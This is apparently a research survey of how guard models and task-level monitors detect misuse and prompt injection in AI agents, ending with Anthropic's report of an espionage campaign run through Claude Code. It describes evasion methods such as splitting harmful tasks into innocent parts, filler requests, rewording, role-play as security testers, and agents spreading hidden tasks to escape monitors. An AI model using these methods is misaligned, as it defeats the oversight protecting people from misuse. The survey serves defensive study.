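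Laboratory work is another obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of procedures that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a real benefit. A pooled analysis of the separate tasks estimates that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

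The models in that trial ran without safety classifiers, so the participants had no need to split their questions to get past one. Splitting can at best extract what an unguarded model would provide if asked directly. The trial therefore gives a rough upper limit on what splitting could have added for novices in a laboratory in mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the limit has probably risen. The limit also applies only to work that people do by hand. Falsifying an audit log involves no laboratory work, and in DecompBench the agents did the whole job themselves.

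## Tests of guard models on tool calls and code

Guard models trained on chat text catch most harmful agent actions when the user's request is openly harmful, but they miss most of the other unsafe actions that researchers have tested. Guards trained on agents' work do far better against prompt injection but have little or no advantage against misuse. Hardly anyone has tested either kind of guard on harm that exists only in a file.

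### Why a tool call is hard to judge

A tool call is structured data consisting of a tool name and a set of arguments. A classifier trained on prose could read the text in a call that saves a cake recipe, but many calls contain no prose. A call whose only argument is a file name may open the file, delete it or email it to a stranger, depending on the tool. A guard needs the tool's description to distinguish these cases.

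The conversion script is harder to judge. It needn't contain any ingredients or amounts, because those are in the newspaper column. A guard given only the script can detect that it converts units, but the recipe appears only when the script runs. To predict the output, the guard would also need the column and have to work through the program, which is easy for a ten-line script but can be very hard for a long one.

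### Traces with one unsafe step

To test guards on actions, researchers need traces in which they know which step is unsafe. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) made more than a thousand of these by editing harmless ones. They ran five models on a public test of tool use and kept only the traces in which the model did everything correctly. A checking routine then identified which of twelve kinds of problem could plausibly occur at each step. A second routine inserted the problem, using fixed code to change the data and sometimes a language model to supply the wording.

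For example, the routine might add an unnecessary field for a password-like key to a weather tool and have the agent fill it in. The trace ends there, so the guard has to judge the call before it runs.

Two of the twelve kinds are prompt injection and three are leaks of private data. The other seven are malfunctions, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. The user doesn't want something harmful in any of them, so the benchmark tests whether guards can read tool calls but not how well they detect misuse.

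Chen, Huang and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose language models and 7 specialised guards. The table shows some of the results when they asked the models only whether a trace was safe, without describing the risks. The figures for unsafe traces are averages recalculated from the results for each of the twelve kinds, because the paper's own averages appear to include the harmless traces.

| System | Type | Unsafe traces flagged | Harmless traces flagged |
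|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | guard | 14% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | guard | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | guard | 4% | 1% |
| Google Cloud's guard | guard | 91% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 73% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | general | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | general | 88% | 86% |

Most of the guards flagged almost nothing, and most of the general models flagged almost everything. The gap between the two columns measures how well a system separates unsafe traces from harmless ones. The best system in this test, gpt-oss-120b, had a gap of 18 points, compared with 11 for Llama Guard and 9 for GPT-5 mini. The paper concludes that general models consistently outperform specialised guards, but these results don't support that, because the general models mostly flagged more of both the unsafe and the harmless traces.

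Some models did much better when they were instead asked to label each trace as harmless or assign it to one of four groups of problems. Qwen3-14B classified 83% of the unsafe traces correctly and mislabelled only 16% of the harmless ones. All four Qwen3 models improved, but no other model averaged above 60% across unsafe and harmless traces. Most of the guards couldn't take this version of the test because their categories are fixed.

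### What predicted success

Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared the models' scores with the same models' results on other tests. The correlation was 0.80 with a test of how accurately they describe structured data, 0.63 with a coding test and 0.05 with a test of resistance to jailbreaks. The researchers conclude that the models' main difficulty is reading the data, because a model has to understand a nested tool call before it can find anything wrong with it.

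This is plausible for the risks they tested, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Seven of the twelve problems are malfunctions that a careful reader of the tool descriptions would notice without knowing what is harmful. Resistance to jailbreaks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a different skill from noticing harm in another model's work. The researchers also used F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The benchmark has about twelve unsafe traces for every harmless one, so if F1 treats "unsafe" as the category to find, a model that flagged every trace would score about 0.96. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect how readily a model flags traces.

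Longer traces didn't make detection worse. Accuracy was fairly steady up to about 22,000 characters and was higher in traces of 15 or more steps than in five-step traces. Alfano and colleagues found that detection did get worse with length in Reflection AI's data, but their tasks were typically several times longer.

### Guards trained on agents' work

Several research groups have trained guards on traces instead of chats. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a guard that diagnoses finished traces. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, which judges each call before it runs. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) covers prompts, chats and agent traces with one model. In *StepGuard* (2026), Zheng, Li and colleagues trained a guard for both finished traces and single calls, and retested several of the others. The Shanghai laboratory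 took part in all of this work except AprielGuard, so the retest isn't fully independent.

| Guard | Input | Labels | Point at which it can stop a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | A finished trace | Safe or unsafe, then the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the kind of harm | None, because every call has already run |
| TS-Guard | The user's request, earlier steps and the proposed call | Whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an injected attack, and a rating of safe, controversial or unsafe | Before the call runs |
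| AprielGuard | A prompt, a conversation or an agent trace | Safe or unsafe, and separately attack or no attack | Wherever a developer places it, though its benchmark tests only classification |
| StepGuard | A finished trace, or earlier steps and the proposed call | Safe or unsafe, the type of risk and the unsafe step | Before the call runs, when it judges single calls |

AgentDoG tested its guard models on ATBench, its own collection of 500 synthetic traces, half of them unsafe. The best version flagged 95.6% of the unsafe traces and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.8% of the unsafe traces and Qwen3Guard 10.8%. GPT-5.2 flagged 97.6% with no special training for the task, so AgentDoG's achievement is that a model with only four billion parameters comes close to a leading one.

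AgentDoG probably had an advantage on ATBench because the same process generated both the benchmark and AgentDoG's training data, although with different tools. On R-Judge, an older collection by other researchers, it still flagged 98.0% of the unsafe traces, compared with 46.4% for Llama Guard. But its accuracy fell from 92.8% in the original ATBench test to 61.9% when Zheng and colleagues used a newer version. The new version seems to be much harder, since GPT-5.4 scored only 65.9%.

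AgentDoG also did badly at judging single steps. It recognised 98.8% of the unsafe actions but wrongly flagged 73.5% of the safe ones, so a provider can't turn it into a live guard simply by running it on the unfinished trace after every step.

*AprielGuard* tests the same guards on chat and on agent traces. Granite Guardian's recall fell from 90% on the chat tests to 28% on the agent traces, Qwen3Guard's from 94% to 25% and Llama Guard 3's from 68% to 23%. AprielGuard's recall fell from 89% to 77%, and it flagged 2% of the safe agent traces. ServiceNow built both the guard and the agent benchmark around its own list of risks, so the results probably overstate AprielGuard's lead. The drop for the other guards is more convincing because *AgentDoG* and Chen, Huang and colleagues also found very low recall for guards of this kind.

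### Results for misuse and for prompt injection

These averages combine misuse with other problems. In ATBench, a malicious user is only one of eight sources of risk. If the sources are about equally common, as the designers intended, roughly 30 of the 250 unsafe traces involve a malicious user. In ServiceNow's agent benchmark, 94% of the unsafe traces contain an attack, which may target the agent's prompt, tools or memory. The other 142 unsafe traces contain no attack.

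The benchmark by Mou and colleagues makes it possible to separate harmful user requests from attacks that arrive through a tool. The steps with harmful requests come from AgentHarm, a collection of agent tasks, and those with tool attacks come from AgentDojo, where the user is honest. The table counts steps with the middle rating, "controversial", as unsafe. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and number of steps.

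| Guard | Misuse: recall | Misuse: false positives | Injection: recall | Injection: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81% | 18% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85% | 31% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 46% | 89% | 7% |

Chat guards are almost useless against injection but fairly good at detecting this kind of misuse. TS-Guard does far better against injection. On misuse, it catches more than Llama Guard but also flags nearly half of the safe steps. Some of those may be harmless steps within harmful tasks, where a false alarm does little damage.

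The chat guards compare even more favourably in the retest by Zheng and colleagues. On the misuse steps, Llama Guard 3 was right 82.2% of the time and Qwen3Guard 80.0%, ahead of TS-Guard (76.2%), StepGuard (73.8%) and GPT-5.4 (68.8%). StepGuard was right on 95.7% of the injection steps.

The chat guards probably do well on AgentHarm because the user's request is part of their input and openly harmful. They can flag the step without understanding the tool call. Relying on the request doesn't work when it sounds innocent, as the browsing experiments and DecompBench showed. A better test would keep the harmful calls and replace the request with an innocent one, but none of these studies reports that comparison.

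Guards can also control a running agent. Without one, a GPT-4o agent refused 62.5% of the harmful AgentHarm tasks. With TS-Guard, it refused 96.6% if a flag ended the task, and 94.3% if the agent received an explanation of the flag and continued. Under prompt injection, the agent completed 42.8% of honest users' tasks when it could continue after a flag, compared with 20.8% when a flag ended the task. Part of this difference may come from a separate input filter in the version that ended tasks. When the user is misusing the agent, there is no honest task to complete, so a provider loses little by stopping the agent at once.

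How much a guard hinders honest users also depends on the threat. Zheng and colleagues report that, against prompt injection, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% while completed work fell by only 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, StepGuard cut the score for harmful work from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, a loss of about a quarter of the harmless tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. No other guard they tested had a clearly better balance between preventing harmful work and allowing harmless work.

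A guard can become too cautious if it learns that certain tools are dangerous. Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent this by generating traces that are identical up to one step, where the agent either does something unsafe, refuses or finds a safe alternative. They also added harmless tasks that use the same tools. These tasks raised an early version's F1 on the misuse steps from 69.2 to 75.2, so the guard had probably been relying partly on which tools appeared in a trace.

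### Checking before or after a call

A check that runs before a tool call can prevent the call's effects, but it can't use the call's result. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a typical check of this kind. The check receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments, the tool's description and notes on its effects. It doesn't receive the model's reasoning or the text of the agent's "skills", which are ready-made instructions the agent loads for particular jobs. If the check fails or takes too long, the system blocks the call. In a task with hundreds of calls, the 20-step limit would leave out most of the earlier work.

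*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that false alarms at this stage do relatively little harm, because a call blocked by mistake wastes one step, which the agent can retry or repair, whereas a bad call may corrupt files or data. That argument concerns agents that make mistakes. If the user is malicious, the agent's freedom to try another way also helps the attacker.

A check after a tool call has more evidence than one before it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes how such checks inspect traces, outputs and side effects to support audits and repairs. In the cake task, a check before the conversion script runs would find only arithmetic, but a check afterwards could inspect the resulting amounts. The later check could then withhold the output, stop the remaining steps or report the account.

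Whether that is soon enough depends on where the result goes. If the agent works on the provider's computers, the provider can check the file before the user downloads it. If the agent works on the user's own machine, as Codex often does, the user already has the file. A later check also can't undo an email or a payment, so the provider has to decide whether to allow such actions before the call, even with less evidence.

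A check also has to finish before the action starts. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tests agents in workspaces that contain planted dangerous files. In one case, Claude Opus 5 ran a suspicious program and inspected it in the same message, so its warning came after the program had run. Claude Sonnet 5 also recognised the danger only afterwards, and GPT-6 Astra ran a program after failing to read it. These agents were doing their own checking for honest users, but a separate guard that worked in parallel with the tool would have the same problem.

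Some systems compare an agent's actions with its usual behaviour. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes one, Agent-Sentry, that stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful injections and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. Injected instructions tend to pull an agent away from its normal routine, which such a system can detect. Misuse is often harder to detect this way because it can involve the same steps as a harmless baking task, such as searching the web, converting units and saving a file.

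### Harm that exists only in a file

None of the benchmarks covered here isolates cases where the harmful content exists only in a saved file or a program's output. The TraceSafe traces stop before the unsafe call runs, so there is no output from that call to inspect. DecompBench checks the final state of files and databases, where the harm would be, but the guards it tested received only the instructions.

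The closest match is ATBench-Codex, an extension of ATBench to coding agents introduced in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026). According to *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), its risks may lie in repository files, build scripts, test outputs or the agent's code changes. Each case combines the conversation with a structured record of the run. The benchmark tests whether a guard can recognise harm in that material, but not how much it misses when a file's contents are never recorded.

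Researchers could measure that directly by running the same task twice, putting the recipe in the agent's reply the first time and only in a saved file the second. A guard that can read the file might do equally well both times, but one that can't would have to infer the recipe from the agent's tool calls in the second run.

Access to the file may not be enough if it isn't plain text. The planted program that Opus 5 ran in *APEX-Harm* was compiled Python. Opus 5 used a disassembler, which turns compiled code into readable instructions, to find out what the program did. A text classifier would need the same conversion, and similar preparation for spreadsheets, images and compressed archives.

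## Experiments on monitors that follow a whole task

A monitor that reads a whole task can connect steps that look harmless on their own. In the most detailed test so far, the best monitors flagged about 95% of harmful tasks that a user had split into parts, nearly always before the harm was complete. But they also flagged up to 10% of legitimate tasks, which is far too many for a provider to block or for people to review.

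### What a monitor sees, when it scores and what it judges

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices: which part of the trace it receives (its view), when it gives a score (its cadence), and what the score measures. It might give a score after every message or only after the agent's messages. The score could measure how malicious the user's requests seem when taken together, or how harmful the agent's latest action is. The monitor raises a flag when a score reaches a threshold.

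The points at which a monitor scores a conversation affect how soon it can react. A monitor that scores user messages can flag a request before the agent responds, while one that scores only the agent's messages can't react until the agent has output a message describing what it will do.

According to *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), a monitor that checks each part of a task separately misses the harm only if every part is harmless by itself and the parts also look the same as ordinary traffic to the monitor. Individually harmless parts may still differ statistically from what honest users send, so the monitor may still be able to detect the harmful task.

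A monitor that reads each subagent's trace separately has no advantage over one that reads single messages. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the orchestrator's trace, because it contains every instruction the orchestrator sent.

Reading the whole history can be expensive. If a task has n messages of equal length and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it reads

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

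messages in total. That is 465 messages for a task of 30, and about 500 times the length of the task for one of 1,000. A monitor can avoid much of this by storing its earlier computation, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

### Scoring after every part

The split tasks in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues come from DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They turned each harmful task, adapted from AgentHarm, into a series of harmless-looking requests, which people then checked. The agent part of the dataset has 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful series has three to thirteen requests (median seven), and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

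Chen, Joshi and colleagues also proposed a sequential monitor. After each request, it reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that the goal is harmful, and stops the task if the estimate crosses a threshold. According to Pramod and colleagues' summary of the results, a small model with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning in its prompt beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. The scoring was generous in counting any flag at or before the marked request as a success. A monitor therefore got full credit for flagging the first request, even if that request revealed nothing.

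When Pramod and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer models, even a Qwen model with two billion parameters achieved an AUC above 0.9 on split tasks (0.5 is guessing) when it read the whole history. Step-by-step reasoning made Gemma 4, an open model from Google, write 49 to 80 times as much text but raised its AUC by only 0.013 to 0.036, and it slightly lowered the AUC of Qwen3.6. With worked examples in the prompt, Gemma gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of honest tasks, so no threshold could keep its false-positive rate within 10%.

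Chen, Joshi and colleagues found that placing unrelated harmless tasks between the parts of a harmful task made its goal harder to recognise. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reports the same weakness on 50 split tasks. Its monitors distinguished malicious users from harmless ones with up to 86% accuracy, but unrelated subtasks reduced that accuracy drastically. Neither better prompts nor groups of monitors reliably helped, and more capable models were not necessarily better monitors.

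Pramod and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with probability one half. Recall fell by one to five percentage points on Gemma, and AUC by at most 0.012. The amount of filler may explain part of the difference. A task with seven parts has six gaps and would get about three extra requests, so most of the conversation would still be about the harmful goal. Hundreds of unrelated requests would be a harder test.

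### The harm window

DecomposedHarm contains only the users' requests. To get full traces, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 write the agent's messages and tool calls, along with simulated tool results. They added 2,828 traces with prompt injection and 1,644 in which the agent refuses partway, bringing the total to about 6,200.

They also marked a harm window in each harmful trace. It opens with the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful and closes with the tool call that carries out the user's overall goal. In one 72-message trace, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to an outsider at message 68, so the window runs from 25 to 68. A flag at message 14 is early because the draft hasn't harmed anyone, and a flag at message 71 is too late to prevent anything. The median window is 10 messages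 long for split tasks and only 2 for injection.

The monitor's objective is then to

maximise P(first flag is inside the window | harmful task)

while keeping P(any flag | honest task) ≤ 0.10

Pramod and colleagues also report recall, which counts a harmful trace as caught if it is flagged at any point, and AUC, which they calculate using the highest message score in each trace. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and neither measure accounts for timing.

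The table gives the results on split tasks with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor sees | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The action in it | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 |
| The whole history | The intent of the tasks taken together | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 |
| The whole history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 |
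| Suspicious quotes from the history | How suspicious they make the agent look | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 |

The last monitor calls the model twice, first to pick at least five quotes from the history and then to rate the agent using only those quotes and the user's first message.

Reading the history raised recall on DecomposedHarm from 0.784 to around 0.95. That is a substantial gain, but 0.784 is surprisingly high for a monitor that reads single messages, given that the tasks are supposed to look harmless in parts. In DecompBench, the simulated office, guard models labelled about 97% of the separate instructions harmless. The requests in DecomposedHarm may look harmless too, but the agent's responses often don't, because breaking into an account is recognisably harmful whatever comes before it. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how monitors would handle a task like the cake, in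 which nearly every action is innocent.

The difference in timing between 0.166 and 0.433 comes mostly from which messages each monitor scores, so it is not a strong argument for judging actions. The monitor that judges intent also scores user messages, and it often flags a request just before the agent commits to carrying it out, which is one message too early to count. When Pramod and colleagues ignored all scores on messages other than the agent's, its figure rose from 0.166 to 0.410.

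### Early flags

Those in-window shares are also optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same traces they reported results on. They repeated the test with thresholds set on a separate set of honest tasks. The next table shows the percentage of harmful tasks by where the first flag fell.

| Monitor | Honest tasks flagged | Early | In window | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
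| Current message, action | 8.6 | 43.5 | 33.4 | 1.4 | 21.6 |
| Whole history, intent | 8.0 | 88.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Whole history, action | 13.0 | 74.0 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Quotes from the history | 8.0 | 52.0 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 8.3 |

By this measure, the single-message monitor has better timing than the action monitor, which judges actions using the whole history. But nearly all the flags outside the window are early. If early flags count as successes, the action monitor caught 95.4% of harmful tasks before the damage was complete, though it exceeded the false-positive limit. The intent monitor caught 92.6% within the limit, and the single-message monitor caught 76.9%.

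Whether early flags should count depends on the threat. Pramod and colleagues regard them as disruptive, which makes sense for prompt injection, where stopping the agent too soon interrupts an honest user. In misuse, the user is the attacker, so stopping early interrupts nobody who deserves help, and the false-positive rate already measures the harm to honest users. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 were on preparation for the harm, such as drafting a phishing message, 2 were on steps that were already harmful, and only 1 had no basis. The in-window share therefore greatly understates how useful these monitors are against misuse.

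An early flag gives a human reviewer less evidence for deciding what to do about the user. A draft email, for example, is weaker evidence than a sent one, and a provider might reasonably want more before closing an account. In the meantime, the provider could pause the task or watch it more closely.

### Judging actions and judging content

Judging intent from the content of the conversation works for split tasks but fails for prompt injection, where the AUC falls to 0.521. Every injection trace in the benchmark contains the hidden instruction, even the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it and finishes the honest user's task. A monitor that looks for malicious text therefore finds it in both harmful and harmless traces. Gemma gave the highest possible score to 63% of the harmless injection traces, so the threshold can't separate them from the harmful ones.

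The monitor that judges the agent's action reached an AUC of 0.985 on the same traces, and 94.9% of its first flags fell inside the window. In a closer comparison, Pramod and colleagues took one of the prompts by Chen, Joshi and colleagues, added the agent's messages to the input and asked about the agent's latest action. AUC on injection rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6. Some of the increase may come from adding the messages, since the original prompt gave the monitor no information about what the agent did.

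For misuse alone, the two approaches perform almost equally well. Judging actions instead of intent lowered the AUC on split tasks by 0.008. A provider that wants one monitor for both misuse and injection should have it judge actions, but a provider with a separate defence against injection has less reason to switch. The advantage on injection also depends on a capable monitor. In the Qwen3.5 family, the action monitor's AUC on injection fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with two billion.

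Guard models that read the conversation so far did fairly well on split tasks too. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913, which rose to 0.928 when the researchers replaced its built-in categories with their own policy. Its AUC on injection was about 0.80 either way. Pramod and colleagues suggest that the guards' trouble comes from what they look for, whereas *TraceSafe* attributes it to difficulty reading structured data. Pramod and colleagues cite a test in which giving the guards each message as a separate turn changed AUC by at most 0.019. But that test changed only how the messages were grouped, not the data in the tool calls, so it doesn't rule out the explanation in *TraceSafe*.

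### When the agent refuses

A monitor should ideally distinguish an agent that does something harmful from one that is about to refuse. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied harmful traces up to a certain point and ended them with a refusal. When the agent refused at its first chance to do something harmful, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28–48% of the traces for most of the models used as monitors. Nearly all of these flags were on the agent's preparations before the refusal.

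The monitors that judge intent had a different problem, as most models gave the refusal message a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. An agent that declines because a request looks like fraud states in its refusal that the user may be attempting fraud, and the monitor treats that statement as confirmation.

Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. The flags are errors if the monitor is meant to stop the agent, but they might help a provider identify malicious users, since the user did ask for something harmful. Reviewers still have to spend time on them, and a provider that counted every flag as a prevented attack would overstate how many attacks its monitor stops.

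### The base rate

Misuse is rare, so even a low false-positive rate can swamp the correct flags. Suppose 100 tasks in a million are harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 94 of the harmful tasks. It also flags a tenth of the other 999,900, which makes 99,990 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

94 / (94 + 99,990) ≈ 1 / 1,065

A reviewer would have to read about 1,065 flagged tasks to find one that was harmful. The rate of 100 in a million is an assumption, but even if misuse were ten times as common, the reviewer would still have to read more than a hundred. The next table shows what happens at lower false-positive rates if recall could be held at 0.94.

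| False-positive rate | False alarms per million tasks | Flagged tasks per harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1,065 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 107 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 6 |

Anthropic's latest *Constitutional Classifiers* flagged 0.05% of production traffic (last row), one two-hundredth of the 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues set. The two rates aren't quite comparable, since the first is for chat traffic and the second is for whole agent tasks. But a provider that considered 0.38% too high for chat is unlikely to let a monitor interrupt one honest task in ten.

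A false-positive rate of 10% is more realistic for the first stage of a cascade like Anthropic's. The second stage would then have to clear 99.5% of the honest tasks it received to lower the overall rate to 0.05%. Pramod and colleagues didn't test such a combination.

Most of their monitors also could not run at a much stricter setting. Gemma gave so many honest tasks the highest score that five of the six combinations of monitor and threat had no threshold that kept false positives within 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better in a smaller test, where at its strictest setting it caught 55% of the harmful split tasks and flagged none of about 130 honest ones. That is encouraging, but a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 2% would also flag none of 130 honest tasks about 7% of the time.

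### Traces written by a model

A single model, Gemma, wrote every agent message and tool result in the benchmark. It was shown the harmful goal beforehand, so its text could have contained clues that a real agent, unaware of the goal, would not leave. To check, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 harmful traces without showing Gemma the goal. The monitor flagged 40 of the new traces, compared with 42 of the originals.

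This is reassuring only for the monitor they tested, which judges intent. Of its 40 first flags, 34 were on user messages, which were identical in both versions. The monitors that judge actions depend much more on the text Gemma wrote, so this check matters most for them.

The timing results depend on labels that also came from a model, Claude Opus 5, which marked where the harm begins in each split task. It found no concrete harm in 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces, and the researchers left those out of the timing and recall figures. When a GPT model independently labelled 40 traces, it chose the same message in 27. The disagreements were mainly about whether an action was harmful enough to count. Since the median window is only 10 messages long, different labels could move many flags into or out of it.

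The attacker in these tests also doesn't adapt. Pramod and colleagues partly addressed this by giving Gemma five attempts to reword traces that a monitor had flagged. At the 10% limit, Gemma got past the action monitor in one of 40 split tasks and none of 40 injections. But a monitor that judges actions should be hard to fool by rewording alone, and a real attacker could also choose different actions.

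In two tests, the agent itself was the adversary and planned its actions to look innocent. In *SLEIGHT-Bench* (2026), a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten trials of each, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Distributed Attacks in Persistent-State AI Control*, Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) had agents spread a hidden task over several code changes, and the agents escaped detection at least 65% of the time. Giving the monitor more history didn't solve the problem, but a monitor that tracked growing suspicion did catch the attacks. A user working through an obedient agent has less control over each step, so the success rate for misuse probably lies between these results and one in 40.

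### Remembering a user's earlier sessions

Monitoring a single task doesn't help if the user spreads the work over several. In the study that measured misuse uplift, Brown and colleagues therefore also built detectors that retain information about a user's earlier requests.

The first test measured how well Llama Guard 3 classified single prompts. It had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76, so the parts contain some trace of their purpose, but less than jailbreaks do.

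The simplest detector with a memory keeps the user's most recent prompts and judges them together. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out. Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from a history of between 10 and 400. A language model read those 30, ordered from most to least suspicious, and decided whether the user was misusing the service. When Llama 3 70B made the decision, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, probably because it is worse at reasoning about a list of prompts.

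The rise in AUC is better evidence that memory helps than the rise in precision, the share of flags that are right, although the improvement in precision looks bigger. With one harmful prompt in a hundred and a recall of 90%, precision was 13.0% with the memory and 1.5% without it. This comparison is misleading because the results without the memory seem to count prompts, while those with it count users. Precision with the memory also stayed between 13% and 19% at every rate of harmful prompts, down to one in 4,000. If histories in that test were no longer than 400 prompts, most of the harmful users would have sent no harmful prompts, leaving nothing to detect. The steady precision may therefore largely reflect how many harmful users the researchers included.

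The test made detection harder than it would be in practice because its harmless prompts were also about dangerous subjects. They came from splitting WMDP questions, which models don't refuse to answer. Most real users don't ask about such subjects, but virologists and security researchers do, and a detector that stores users' most suspicious prompts would build up a long list for each of them.

All of this assumes that the provider can tell which prompts come from the same user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could keep changing accounts, but argue that new accounts take effort to create and may require new payment details, that identity checks could make this harder, and that switching accounts can itself look unusual. These are reasonable obstacles for an individual, but they matter less to a well-funded group. The study didn't test how detection changes when a user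 divides the prompts among several accounts.

### Connecting different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a follow-up by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), tested this with an attack in which an orchestrator divides a hacking exercise among subagents that appear to belong to different users. The orchestrator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that solved none of the harder exercises alone. With GPT-5.2 subagents that didn't know the goal, it solved 37–40% of them. A standard monitor that reads one context at a time caught nearly all attacks that stayed within a single context, but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

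Their defence looks for related work across all users. For each new request, it

1. scores how suspicious the request and its context are
2. converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding
3. adds it to the group of earlier requests with the most similar embeddings, or starts a new group
4. sends the most suspicious members of the group to a language model if the new request is suspicious enough or the group has built up enough evidence, and that model decides whether to refuse the new request

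Comparing a request with the centre of each group is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request, so about 99% of requests have almost no added delay.

The researchers hid the attacks in ordinary coding and web tasks and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of attacks at false-positive rates of 2.4–3.1%, while the standard monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, both caught fewer attacks: the new monitor caught 65.8% at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the standard one. At a looser setting, the new monitor also reduced a measure of how many harmful steps an attack completes before detection from 37.2 to 25.4.

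Linking accounts gives a moderate improvement, but the false-positive rates are still far above what providers accept in chat. The test traffic also contained a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic is likely to. If 100 tasks in a million were harmful, there would be about 10,000 harmless tasks for each harmful one, 100 times as many as in the harder test. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that the advantage of linking accounts shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The harmless tasks were mostly ordinary software work, which is easier to distinguish from hacking than professional security testing would be.

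This study did include attackers who adapted. Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter related requests across several groups and delay a review. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to address both problems.

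Unexpectedly, the monitor could also recognise repeat jailbreak attempts, because people kept reusing variants of the same attack even after switching user IDs. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor flagged more requests, but a longer history within the same conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the connections between requests can still finish part of a task unnoticed.

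## Misuse of agents seen in deployed systems

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, for an attack split into parts, much like the one that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues later tested. Cases like this show that attackers use splitting outside the laboratory. But most of the published detail comes from the companies whose safeguards the attackers got past, and it covers only the users those companies caught.

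### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group wanted to copy valuable information from technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused the two numbers, including CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which says the group breached at least 30 organisations.

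The hackers built software around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and passed them to subagents. They also claimed to work for security firms that were testing a client's defences, and Claude, which is trained to refuse to help with attacks, acted as if this were true. The case confirms that attackers combine the two methods. Anthropic calls the role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, but doesn't separate its effect from that of splitting up the attacks, or report how its classifiers scored the individual requests.

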